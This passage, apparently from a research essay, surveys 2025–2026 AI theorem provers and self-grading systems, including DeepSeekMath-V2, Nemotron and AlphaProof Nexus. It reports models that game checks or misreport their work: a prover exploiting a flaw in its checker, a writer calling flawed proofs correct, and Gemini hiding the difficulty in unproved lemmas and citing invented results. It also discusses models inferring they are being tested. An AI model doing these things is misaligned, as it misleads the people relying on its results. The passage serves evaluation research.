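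The prompts give the models little information about what they are. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's prompts instruct the model to complete some Lean code and, in the mode with reasoning, to write a detailed plan first, but they never state that it is an AI, a prover or a system under test. Seed-Prover 1.5 uses a separate model to check whether the lemmas in a skeleton are true, and its prompt describes that model as "a rigorous mathematician and an expert Lean 4 formalization engineer". Its developers evidently did not think the model needed an accurate description of itself to do careful mathematics, though they don't report whether the role made any difference.

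The published DeepSeek prompts include the theorem's name, such as `imo_1992_p1`, and its statement in English, neither of which AlphaProof's network receives in a proof state. A model that knows about Olympiad benchmarks could infer from the name that it is probably being tested. The name could also help it recall a published solution, even if it did not realize it was being tested. Removing the names from the prompts and comparing the scores would show how much the names help, but not whether they help by revealing the test or by aiding recall.

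Researchers have also found a specialist prover exploiting a flaw in its checking software, which, as with NanoProof, requires no self-knowledge.

### Specialists and general models on the same tasks

In 2025, specialized provers were clearly ahead of general-purpose models at writing Lean. On MiniCTX-v2, a set of problems from real Lean projects, Seed-Prover solved 81.8% and OpenAI's o4-mini solved 44.3%. However, o4-mini had only eight attempts per problem, while Seed-Prover could revise its proofs repeatedly.

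Results on PutnamBench show how quickly the specialists improved, but they do not cleanly compare the two approaches because the best systems combine them. *Seed-Prover 1.5* reports that Hilbert, which pairs a general reasoning model with a specialised Lean prover, solved 70.0% of the problems. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 87.9%, with a natural-language prover descended from a general model writing the first drafts. AlphaProof solved 56.1% using 500 TPU-days per problem, far more chip time than Seed-Prover 1.5's 10 H20-days, though the chips differ. Ren and colleagues had earlier found a sign that such combinations work well. On the validation half of MiniF2F, which they also used for training, DeepSeek-V3 and the small prover together solved 90.2%, almost as many as the 91.0% solved by the finished 671-billion-parameter prover.

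The leading systems now score about the same on the newest competition problems. Ju, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* that AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, one more than Seed-Prover 1.5.

The French company Mistral makes a more direct comparison on its own benchmark, FLTEval. Its specialist, Leanstral, is an open-source agent for large Lean projects, where new proofs have to fit definitions and theorems other people have written. Claude Opus 4.6, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, scored higher than Leanstral but cost far more to run. An independent test would be more convincing, since Mistral made both the benchmark and Leanstral. Prices also include each company's profit and don't directly measure computation.

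General models have since taken on much larger jobs in Lean. In the biggest project that Ju and colleagues describe, an agent called Gauss wrote about 200,000 lines to verify proofs about sphere packing in 8 and 24 dimensions. Claude's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem was far longer. Length is a poor measure of difficulty, since a clumsy proof can be many times longer than a neat one, but the work still required a system to keep an enormous project consistent. If general models keep their lead on such projects, companies will build specialist provers mainly to save money. They would then favour small provers for routine proofs and have little incentive to find out whether a specialist could match a general model on the hardest ones.

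## The 2025 Olympiad and models that grade their own proofs

In July 2025 two general-purpose models reached gold-medal level at the IMO without Lean or any other checking software. An experimental OpenAI model and an advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the gold cutoff. Both read the official problem statements, wrote their proofs in ordinary language, and kept to the contest's limit of four and a half hours per session.

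Aristotle and Seed-Prover also solved five problems that year, but Lean checked their proofs. The two general models had no such check and had to produce one correct solution per problem, so something in each system had to judge the model's own attempts. Of the four kinds of self-knowledge, self-assessment is therefore the most likely to help a model solve mathematical problems.

### What the two companies reported

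IMO coordinators marked Google's solutions by the same criteria as the students'. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, add that the IMO confirmed the answers but did not validate the system or the model behind them. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, reproduces OpenAI's announcement by Alexander Wei, one of the three core researchers. Three former IMO medallists graded each proof independently and then agreed on a score. Because OpenAI hired them, their score is weaker evidence than an official mark, but OpenAI also published the proofs.

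The companies made different claims about how general their models were. Wei's colleague Noam Brown wrote that OpenAI's was not "an IMO-specific model" but a reasoning model with new general-purpose techniques, which make models better at tasks whose results are hard to check. Google said more about preparing its model for mathematics. Luong and Lockhart trained their version of Gemini further with reinforcement learning on theorem-proving and problem-solving data. They also gave it a collection of good solutions to consult and general hints about IMO problems in its instructions.

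Even if OpenAI used general techniques, as it claims, it may have trained the model on a great deal of mathematical data, and outsiders cannot see what data it used. The three researchers also spent a couple of months preparing specifically for the contest.

It is also hard to judge mathematical ability from the results, because the 2025 problems were oddly distributed in difficulty. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the US team. He rated the five solved problems between 5 and 25, and problem 6 at 50, a level that only two other problems had reached since 2000. AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 the year before, so the 2025 contest could not show whether general models had caught up with it. Epoch was more impressed by the models' reliability, since each had a single submission per problem and the five proofs contained no logical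 gaps.

### From many attempts to one answer

A model of this kind works on a problem by writing a long private text in which it tries small cases, proposes a claim, finds that the claim fails, and starts again. It then writes the proof it will submit. Brown says OpenAI's earlier o1 thought for seconds and the Olympiad model for hours. Both companies also ran many lines of reasoning at once. Gemini's "parallel thinking" explores several solutions and combines them before answering. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Brown confirms that OpenAI's system had a multi-agent component but declines to describe it in detail.

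Running many attempts helps only if the system can tell which one is right. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 5% of its attempts and makes 64 of them. The chance that at least one is correct is

$$1 - 0.95^{64} \approx 0.96.$$

If the system picks an attempt at random, its chance of submitting a correct proof is still 5%. A perfect judge, such as Lean's kernel, raises that chance to 96%. If the judge passes every correct proof and 10% of the wrong ones, about nine attempts pass, three of them correct, so the chance is roughly one in three. If it passes only 1% of the wrong ones, the chance is more than 80%. A better judge can therefore improve the result as much as a better prover can.

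MathArena, a project that tests models on new contests, was already using publicly available models this way in July 2025. It had each model write 32 solutions and then judge them against each other in a knockout tournament, which took between 10 and 100 times as much computation as a single answer. According to Epoch, MathArena's organisers said informally that the method improved the results significantly.

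### The missing answer to problem 6

OpenAI's researchers were almost as pleased with the problem their model failed to solve. Problem 6 asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 × 2025 grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. The minimum is 2,112, and as far as Epoch could tell no AI system found it. A natural first idea, leaving the diagonal uncovered and putting one strip on each side of the gap in every row, takes 4,048 tiles.

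Sheryl Hsu, the third member of the team, told Sequoia that after they had spent a lot of computation on the problem, the model replied "No answer" instead of inventing a solution. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), Wei described this as the model "knowing what it doesn't know" and called it one of the early signs of progress. The Decoder's *OpenAI math breakthrough might also mean AI is getting better* relays a second case from Brown. A professor sends him the same test problem after every release, and the new model still could not solve it, but for the first time it recognised that it couldn't.

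The story is probably true. Epoch calls it plausible, since language models are decent judges of solutions to contest problems. But it comes entirely from OpenAI staff and covers only two cases, both of which a model that always replied "No answer" would have passed. Measuring the ability requires knowing how often the model gives up on problems it could have solved and how often it confidently submits a wrong proof. The researchers gave neither figure, and Brown claimed only that the model admits it doesn't know "at least more frequently".

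It is also unclear what "the model" refers to here. In a system that runs many attempts in parallel, a few lines of ordinary code could return "No answer" whenever no attempt passes inspection. The inspection might not be very difficult in this case. It is easy to show that 4,048 tiles are enough, but impossible to prove that fewer are not, because fewer do suffice. An attempted proof that 4,048 is the minimum is therefore missing half of its argument, and a careful reader would notice that no matter who wrote it.

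### DeepSeekMath-V2 and the reward for admitting a mistake

DeepSeek released a model of the same general kind in November 2025 and described its training. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) identifies two weaknesses in the usual method of rewarding correct final answers. A model can reach a correct answer through a wrong argument, and many proof problems have no final answer to check. The paper also reports that models trained this way often declared flawed proofs valid.

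They first trained a grader. They collected 17,503 problems from a website for contest mathematics, had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete proof got 1, a sound proof with small errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0. The grader learned by reinforcement learning to describe a proof's faults and then give its own score s′, with the reward

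$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|,$$

where s is the mathematicians' score.

A grader can still earn the full reward by giving a bad proof 0 and making up the fault. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues added a second model, the meta-verifier, which checks whether the faults in the grader's report are real and justify the score. Multiplying the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's rating raised the average quality of the reports from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. The same model measured that improvement, so a grader that had only learned to write reports that the meta-verifier rates highly would also have shown a gain.

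The grader then supplied the reward for training a proof writer. This worked, but the writer was a poor judge of its own proofs. When Shao and colleagues asked it to write a proof and evaluate it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even where the separate grader easily found the flaws. They therefore changed the reward to

$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{self}}.$$

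The first term is the grader's score for the proof. The second is high if the writer's score for its own proof matches the grader's and the meta-verifier approves of the written evaluation. If the meta-verifier approves fully, the rewards are as follows.

| Grader's score for the proof | Writer's score for itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
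| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model that writes a flawed proof gets some reward if it admits the flaws and none if it claims the proof is correct. Its best way to get more is to find and fix the flaws before submitting the proof.

This reward pushes the writer towards claiming the likelier score rather than a calibrated probability. Suppose the writer gives its proof a 60% chance of being correct and a 40% chance of being worthless. Its average reward is 0.60 if it claims a 1 and about 0.55 if it claims a 0, so it does better by claiming a 1. Because its claim has to match the grader's score, the writer is also rewarded for accepting any kind of argument that the grader wrongly accepts.

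In each round of training, Shao and colleagues first improved the grader, then trained a copy of it to write proofs, and later merged the two skills into one model. As the proofs got better, their faults became harder to see, so the grader needed harder examples. The researchers made these by grading each new proof many times and keeping the lowest score if enough meta-verifier checks confirmed the faults. No human labelled any proofs in the last two rounds.

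For the hardest problems, the finished model writes 64 proofs and grades each of them 64 times. It then takes the 64 best proofs so far and revises each one eight times, using a different grading each time, usually one that found a fault. It repeats this for up to 16 rounds, or until one proof passes all 64 gradings. The system solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems. On the 2024 Putnam it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human contestant scored 90. Mathematicians working with DeepSeek marked the proofs, but the contests were long over, and the training text could have included published solutions.

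Shao and colleagues also tested the writer's self-scores. They ran 32 attempts at each of 31 problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist, with up to seven revisions per attempt, and for each problem picked the proof the writer had scored highest. These proofs scored clearly better than the average attempt. More revisions also raised the average. This is decent evidence that the self-scores carry information, although the judge was DeepSeek's own grader, which came from the same training. Shao and colleagues did not train a version without the self-assessment reward, so the reward's contribution to the final score is unknown.

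### The Nemotron recipe

The Nemotron system that scored 30 points at the 2026 IMO follows DeepSeek's design but leaves out the reward for self-assessment. Moshkov and colleagues set the weight on self-assessment to 0 and the weight on the proof to 1, without testing the alternative.

They worked with three versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra. The first was the public release. For the second, they fine-tuned the release on 414,890 examples written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. More than half of these were gradings of proofs, and only 58,543 were first attempts at a proof. For the third, they used reinforcement learning on 9,597 problems that the release solved only some of the time.

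In the contest, the three versions together made 384 first attempts at each problem, prompted with eight different strategies, such as proving small lemmas first or looking for counterexamples. Each of the two specialists then graded every proof eight times. The system accepted a proof only if it got full marks in all 16 gradings. Otherwise it took up to 16 of the best proofs, attached the graders' criticisms, and asked for 192 revisions, for at most eight rounds. Finally, all three versions scored the finalists from 0 to 7, 16 times each, and the proof with the highest average was submitted to the IMO.

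Moshkov and colleagues checked the graders on 300 proofs. They counted a proof as correct if a jury of three models from other companies (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8) gave it 7 out of 7.

| Who grades, and how many full marks a proof needs | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Public release, 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Reinforcement-learning specialist, 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
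| Fine-tuned specialist, 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both specialists, 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Both specialists, at least 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

The specialists' large apparent advantage over the public release as graders seems to come mostly from being stricter. When the rule allows four dissenting judgments out of 16, the two specialists together make about as many mistakes of each kind as the release does alone. The sample is small, so a measured rate such as 31.6% could really be anywhere from 18% to 45%.

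Strict grading is useful because accepting a wrong proof ends the search for that problem, while a correct proof that is rejected stays near the top of the list, and the system can revise it or submit it at the end.

Repeating a grading helps less than it would if the judgments were independent. If they were, and each had a 90% chance of missing a fault, 16 judgments would all miss it only 19% of the time. In the test on 30 development problems, the system accepted 25 proofs, and the jury disagreed with two of those acceptances. One proof had a trivial slip. The other gave an optimum that a counterexample refutes, yet it had received full marks in all 24 judgments, eight from each version.

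No experiment removes the graders altogether, so their contribution can only be inferred from comparisons. When the reinforcement-learning specialist did everything alone, the proofs accepted in the first round earned 47 of 210 points on the development problems. After seven rounds of criticism and revision, the score was 152. Doubling the number of first attempts from 128 to 256, under a somewhat more lenient rule, raised the score only from 87 to 92. This suggests that criticism matters much more than extra attempts. But the seven later rounds also added up to 896 more attempts, and Moshkov and colleagues did not try that many without criticism.

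In one failed experiment, the system saved computation by judging each draft three times instead of 64 and keeping only the best 32. This discarded the draft that led to the accepted proof in 44% of the problems that the standard system solved by revision. A bad draft can contain the right idea, so a quick check of correctness is a poor guide to whether a draft is promising.

In the second, the model summarised the lessons from all its attempts at a problem and used the summary in revisions. The system progressed faster at first but ended with 42 of 51 problems accepted, compared with 44 without the summaries. InternGeometry, by contrast, did far worse without its record of earlier steps. This may be because InternGeometry has to continue one long construction, whereas each Nemotron revision starts with the whole proof.

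At the 2026 IMO, official graders gave Nemotron full marks on four problems and one point each on the other two. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores of 42, and that Xiaohongshu said it had sent its solutions to the organisers for marking. An investor reported perfect scores for four more models, but Jurnalul's *Inteligența artificială a luat scor perfect la Olimpiada Internațională de Matematică* (2026) notes that agents built on Claude, not the IMO, had marked their solutions.

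### Whether a model's own proofs are special to it

One can object that all this is proof-checking, which has nothing to do with the self, since the proof could be anyone's.

For most of the grading described above, the objection is right. DeepSeek's instructions to the grader contain the problem, the proof and the marking scheme, but don't identify who wrote the proof. In the Nemotron system, each specialist grades proofs from all three versions, including its own, and every judgment counts equally. The fine-tuned specialist accepted eight wrong proofs in the test, and the other specialist rejected six of them. This benefit comes from adding a second grader with different habits, and it would be just as large if neither specialist had written any of the proofs.

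A model grading its own proofs seems to make similar mistakes to outside graders. During the 2026 contest, Nemotron's own graders estimated its total at about 32 points, two more than it got. The jury of outside models later gave about the same estimate, and both overscored the same two problems. Moshkov and colleagues call this a shared blind spot in model-based grading.

DeepSeek's proof writer is the one case where a model may have been more lenient because the work was its own, since it accepted flawed proofs that the separate grader rejected. Perhaps a model is less critical of an argument it has just produced. It is at least as likely that training had given the writer no incentive to be critical, because until then its reward had depended only on the proof. The writer also had to write and grade the proof in a single response of limited length. Shao and colleagues fixed the problem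 without finding out which explanation was correct.

A fairly cheap experiment could test whether a model judges its own proofs differently from other proofs. Researchers would have the model evaluate a proof at the end of the response in which it wrote the proof, then give it the same proof in a new conversation, sometimes with a false statement about who wrote it. If the verdicts agreed, the model would be reading its own work like anyone else's. If it were more lenient in the first case, it would have a bias in its own favor, which is very different from self-knowledge.

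It would be interesting if a model judged its own proofs better just after writing them. The writer has its working, which no other reader sees. It may have tried three times to prove a step and then asserted it, and the finished proof wouldn't show this. DeepSeek makes some use of the working by instructing the writer to go through the steps it doubted and explain why. Researchers could look for the same information inside the network with a probe like the one Nguyen and colleagues trained to detect test awareness. They would train the probe on the model's activity while it writes a proof, to predict whether the proof will be correct, and compare it with a probe on a model that only reads the proof. If the first probe did better, the model would have information about its own reliability that isn't in the proof.

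The instructions also give the writer some information about its situation, which no prover discussed so far received. They include the marking scheme, a statement that someone will apply it, and the warning "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!" Shao and colleagues say they want to make the model aware of its reward function, so that it can pursue the reward by thinking instead of by trial and error. Stating the criteria also removes the guesswork that led OpenAI's o3 to reason about hidden tests.

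This knowledge helps a model write proofs, because how much detail a complete proof needs is a matter of convention, and the writer has to know what the marker expects. But it is knowledge about the marker, of the kind a teacher gives a class before an exam, and a model can use it without any idea of whether it is a student or a program.

Systems that write proofs in ordinary language could hardly pick a good attempt without this kind of self-assessment. The Lean provers solved as many of the 2025 Olympiad problems without it, because the Lean kernel checked their proofs. They may have more trouble without it in combinatorics, AlphaProof's weakest subject.

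## AlphaProof Nexus

In May 2026 Google DeepMind published results from AlphaProof Nexus, a system in which a general-purpose model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, writes proofs in Lean. Some versions can also pass individual steps to AlphaProof, a specialist prover. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, ran the most elaborate version on hundreds of open research problems, then compared it with simpler versions on the problems it had solved.

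This is the closest to a direct comparison between a specialist prover and a general model, because the problems and the final check stayed the same. But AlphaProof and Gemini also differ in size, training data and running cost, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of self-knowledge.

### The four agents

Tsoukalas and colleagues built four agents, which are programs that let a language model take actions, such as editing a file, and return the results to the model.

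Agent A, the basic one, gives Gemini a Lean file that contains the theorem, with `sorry` in place of a proof. Gemini edits the file, and Lean compiles it after each edit and returns any error messages. If gaps remain when Gemini ends a session, it records the session's findings in a comment in the file, and a new session starts from that file. Many copies can run in parallel without sharing anything, and they all stop when one finds a proof.

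Agent B can also send the remaining gaps to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a failure message. AlphaProof runs here in a low-compute mode, usually with 400 search steps per goal and without its extra training on variants of a problem.

Agent C has ten copies that share their drafts. Choosing a good draft is hard because Lean says only whether a proof is complete, and almost none are. A cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, therefore ranks seven drafts at a time for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and the system converts the rankings into Elo ratings, the scale used for chess players. Each copy then picks the draft to work on next from the 64 with the highest ratings, using the score

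$$q + 0.2\,\frac{\sqrt{V}}{v+1}.$$

Here q is the draft's rating, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, v is the number of times the system has picked that draft, and V is the total number of picks. After 100 picks, a draft that has never been picked gets a bonus of 2, while one picked nine times gets 0.2. AlphaProof chooses tactics with a similar formula.

Agent D combines the shared drafts with AlphaProof. It also stores AlphaProof's result for each goal, so that ten copies don't each compute the same proof.

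### What agent D solved

Tsoukalas and colleagues ran agent D on all 353 Erdős problems that volunteers had stated in Lean by early February 2026. It solved nine, for a few hundred dollars each. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), where mathematicians record sequences and their guesses about them. Gemini had translated these conjectures into Lean, so the agent first had to prove that each Lean definition gave the correct first few terms.

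The nine Erdős solutions cover seven numbered problems, because two of them have two parts each. In problem 12, a proof of the second part also settles the first. Both parts dated from 1970, and mathematicians had made partial progress on them. But after DeepMind published the proofs, someone noticed that a small change to the original paper's construction would also have worked. Problem 846 turned out to follow from an argument by three mathematicians, and an OpenAI model had solved it independently.

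The success rate was 2.5%. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* notes that this is close to the 1–2% that the mathematician Terence Tao had given for AI on Erdős problems, with successes concentrated among the easier ones. The cost of a few hundred dollars per problem excludes the 344 failures.

Mathematicians also used agent D on their own questions. It settled a case of an algebraic geometry question that had been open for about fifteen years. According to Aarhus University, its mathematician Gergely Bérczi was the first research mathematician to work with the system, and he chose suitable problems and checked the solutions.

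People also had to decide what some questions meant. The agent solved a problem from Ben Green's list of open questions with certain functions taken to be real-valued, and Green then explained that he had meant complex-valued functions. Numerical experiments suggested a counterexample to the intended version, and the agent proved that it was one.

### What the simpler agents solved

To find out which parts mattered, Tsoukalas and colleagues ran all four agents on the nine solved problems. Agents C and D made ten attempts at each problem, with ten copies per attempt. Agents A and B made 100 single-copy attempts, which the researchers sorted into ten groups of ten. A group counted as a success if any copy in it found a proof.

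| Erdős problem | A: basic | B: with AlphaProof | C: shared drafts | D: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12(i) | 10 | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| 12(ii) | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 26 (variant) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 125 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 138 (variant) | 10 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 152 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| 741(i) | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 741(ii) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 846 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |

The basic agent solved all nine problems. It succeeded in 79 of 90 groups, compared with 72 of 90 attempts for agent D. Agent D was two to five times cheaper than A and B on problems 125 and 138, but cost about twice as much on the others. Costs ranged from less than $25 on 741(ii) to many hundreds of dollars on 152. These figures exclude AlphaProof's own computation, about 27.5 TPU-hours or $60 per problem, though the researchers say that including it would not change the outcome beyond the margin of error.

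The choice of problems favours agent D, which makes it more impressive that A matched D on them. All nine were chosen because D had solved them, so the list excludes any problem that A could solve and D could not. D solved problem 152 in only one of ten attempts, which suggests that its first solution involved some luck. D or A might also solve some of the 344 failed problems one time in ten. Nobody ran the basic agent on all 353 problems, so its overall score is unknown.

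Agents C and D differ only in whether they use AlphaProof, so comparing them gives the clearest estimate of its effect. With AlphaProof, successes rose from none to five on problem 125 and from five to ten on problem 138, but fell from three to one on problem 152. Adding AlphaProof to the basic agent barely changed the number of successes. AlphaProof seems to help when the general model has a good plan and many small steps remain.

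AlphaProof alone solved none of the nine. It had about 64 TPU-hours per problem, roughly a nineteenth of the smaller compute budget DeepMind had earlier used for AlphaProof's extra training on variants, so the test is weak evidence of what AlphaProof can do at full strength. Two smaller general models, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, also solved none in the basic loop, even with 100 copies and 24 hours. Adding AlphaProof to Gemini 3.0 Flash didn't help.

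The smaller Gemini models are also general-purpose and can presumably say that they are AI systems. That knowledge isn't enough to solve these problems, and the gap between the small and large models is probably due to differences in mathematical and programming ability.

### Erdős problem 125

Problem 125 concerns two sets of whole numbers. Set A contains the numbers that use only the digits 0 and 1 when written in base 3, such as 0, 1, 3, 4, 9 and 10. Set B does the same for base 4, so it starts with 0, 1, 4, 5 and 16. Every whole number up to 61 is the sum of a member of A and a member of B, but 62 is not. The problem asks whether A + B, the set of all such sums, has positive lower density, meaning that the share of numbers that are such sums stays above some fixed positive level as the range counted grows. It had been open since 1996.

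The answer is no, because powers of 3 and powers of 4 sometimes nearly coincide. For example, 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256. The largest member of A below 243 is 121, and the largest member of B below 256 is 85. Their sum is 206, so A + B contains no number from 207 to 242, which is about 15% of the numbers below 243. There are always larger powers whose ratio is even closer to 1. The proof shows that from any starting scale one can find a larger scale where the share of numbers in A + B is at most 0.99 times what it was. Repeating this step brings the share as close to zero as one likes.

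Tsoukalas and colleagues give a condensed record of one session on this problem. The Lean statement leaves a blank for the answer, so Gemini had to choose true or false and write a proof. It had some earlier drafts, with their Elo ratings, and a current plan that assumed the answer was true.

Gemini reasoned for about five minutes and decided that the answer should be false. It rewrote the file and sent four lemmas to AlphaProof. Three gave bounds on the sizes of the sets, and the last, `independent_bases_zero_density`, said that the lower density of A + B is zero. After ten minutes, AlphaProof had proved the three bounds and failed on the last lemma, which restated the whole problem.

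Gemini's reasoning then described this lemma as "too monolithic". Gemini added one lemma saying that the ratio of a power of 3 to a power of 4 can be arbitrarily close to 1, and another bounding the gaps where this happens, then derived the difficult lemma from them. After a few more edits, AlphaProof proved everything in under three minutes. Gemini contributed the idea about nearly equal powers, and AlphaProof supplied the detailed steps.

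### Which self-knowledge the agents use

When Gemini decided to split the lemma, it was judging AlphaProof's ability rather than its own. AlphaProof had just failed to prove the lemma, and Gemini inferred that the lemma was too big for it. A person who had never written a Lean proof could make the same inference about an assistant. In agent A, Gemini has to fill the gaps itself, so judging whether a step is small enough is closer to self-assessment, though much of the evidence for that judgment still comes from Lean's error messages.

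Gemini's knowledge of its own identity seems to play no part in AlphaProof Nexus. The prompts describe Gemini as "a world-class mathematician and Lean 4 expert", and Seed-Prover 1.5's prompt describes its checking model in a similar way. The published parts of the AlphaProof Nexus prompts do not identify Gemini as a language model.

The basic agent's prompt discourages the model from judging its chances realistically. It mentions George Dantzig, who solved two famous open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework, and urges the model to believe in its ability to find creative solutions. An accurate estimate of the chance of solving an open Erdős problem would be a few per cent, and a model that acted on that estimate might stop early. The researchers don't report a comparison without this passage, so it is unclear whether it improves the results.

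The prompt does describe some of Gemini's working conditions. Only the file carries over to the next session, so Gemini has to record any findings in comments, and the system discards a session whose final code does not compile. This is closer to a planning self-model than anything in the Lean provers' published prompts, though the information would be just as useful to people working on a proof in shifts. The prompt also instructs Gemini to work as if there were no next session, which leaves it little reason to pace itself.

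*OEIS Open*, a benchmark from Epoch AI, gives weak evidence that more help with planning would not matter. Its basic agent has a tool that reports how much time and how many tokens remain. Epoch also tried an agent with a permanent memory, a to-do list and the ability to delegate work to other copies, but these features did not increase the number of conjectures solved in a sample of 100. The evidence is weak because many of the solved conjectures cost less than $10 and may not have needed much planning.

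### Failed attempts

Most attempts failed. Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the drafts with the highest Elo ratings on a random sample of unsolved problems. They found that Gemini often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into a helper lemma that repeated the theorem in slightly different words. It left that lemma unproved, so the rest of the file could look like a nearly finished proof. Gemini did this despite explicit instructions not to. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's plan for the 1992 Olympiad problem had the same fault.

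In other drafts, Gemini left a lemma unproved and labeled it an established result from the mathematical literature. The researchers looked for these results and found that Gemini had invented them. A human mathematician can usually tell a theorem they remember from one they only hope is true, so Gemini failed here to assess its own memory.

The raters were prompted to penalise drafts that left the main idea unproved, yet such drafts were among the highest rated. Perhaps every draft for those problems was bad, or Gemini 3.0 Flash failed to detect the trick. Either way, Lean kept the errors out of the results.

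The Lean statements sometimes needed correcting. For problem 125, the agent first answered a version that used a stricter notion of density, and the researchers then changed the statement to use lower density. *h1*, a later system from Meta, found a short disproof of the Lean version of the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in the early 2000s. The Lean statement left out one of the theorem's assumptions.

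### Specialist provers and simple loops

Tsoukalas and colleagues see "an ongoing shift from specialized trained systems toward simple agentic loops". They chose agent D for the main run because simple loops were doing poorly on competition problems when they planned the run. General models then improved quickly. The researchers think agent D still has an advantage on the hardest problems, but expect that advantage to shrink.

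General models may replace specialist provers, and simple programs may replace elaborate ones, but either change can happen without the other. *MerLean-Prover* (2026), for example, uses only a general model but gives it separate roles for planning, writing Lean and checking. Only the shift to general models is relevant to whether mathematical ability comes with self-knowledge.

There is good evidence that elaborate programs add less than DeepMind expected. *OEIS Open* ran a minimal agent on the same 492 integer-sequence conjectures, with a limit of $50 each. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 (30%), GPT-5.5 settled 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%, while AlphaProof Nexus had settled 44 (9%). The average cost per solved conjecture was $6 to $10, compared with DeepMind's estimate of about $10 for AlphaProof Nexus. But GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were two to three months newer than Gemini 3.1 Pro. People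 had also checked DeepMind's 44 solutions for translation errors. Epoch did not do this, so some of the 147 may solve badly translated conjectures.

Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *h1*, remove the difference between models by running their own simple loop with Gemini 3.1 Pro. On five of the Erdős problems, it gave a better combination of success rate and cost than the full AlphaProof Nexus. The comparison omits problem 125, on which agent D had its clearest advantage, because all their attempts at it ran into Lean's time limits. They also found that the details of a simple loop matter a great deal. Gemini 3 Flash did worse than Claude Opus 4.5 in another simple loop, but better in h1 with the same budget, because it used the tools and stored text more efficiently.

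Some direct evidence also supports the shift away from specialists. Moalla and colleagues tested general models on 100 research conjectures with known solutions, of which AlphaProof had solved 50. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive general model, also solved 50 in h1 with a spending limit of about 30 cents per problem, and 64 with a limit of $4.89. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 78. The general models may have seen some of the solutions in their training text, though they still had to write them in Lean. *LAMP* (2026) cites earlier work that found specialist provers became less effective in unfamiliar areas of mathematics, as one would expect if their training covered a narrow range of problems.

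AlphaProof's remaining role is therefore to do routine steps more cheaply than a large general model. It may have saved money on problems 125 and 138, but it has to compete with general models that are getting cheaper. Using it this way also does little to limit what the whole system knows about itself. Gemini reads the problem, makes the plan and decides when to call AlphaProof, so any knowledge it has of its identity or situation is still available for those decisions.

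## Open problems solved by general-purpose models in 2026

In 2026, general-purpose models from OpenAI and Anthropic went from solving minor open problems to solving some of the most famous ones in mathematics. Two of these are among the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars for each of the seven since 2000. The models are hard to study because OpenAI has not released its own and outsiders know little about how either company trained theirs.

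| Date | Result | System | What people did | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture | unreleased OpenAI model | chose the problems, later simplified the proof | outside mathematicians checked the proof |
| 8 September | Breakdown of the Navier–Stokes equations under a smooth force | unreleased OpenAI model running about 10,000 agents | chose the problem, redirected agents, passed ideas between groups | Lean accepts a proof, but it differs from the paper |
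| 6 October | 372 families of results | unreleased OpenAI model, mostly one agent per problem | chose the problems, selected and organised the results | Lean proofs for about 42% of the main results |
| 20 November | Riemann Hypothesis | Claude, with the mathematician Levent Alpöge | Alpöge worked on the proof with Claude | several independent checkers accept the Lean proof, but there is no paper |

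### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Evenly spaced points on a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős did better by shrinking the grid until a longer distance, such as the √65 between (0, 0) and (4, 7), becomes the unit. The number 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 4² + 7² and 8² + 1². Allowing for signs and order, a point far from the edge of the grid has 16 others at distance √65, compared with four at distance 1.

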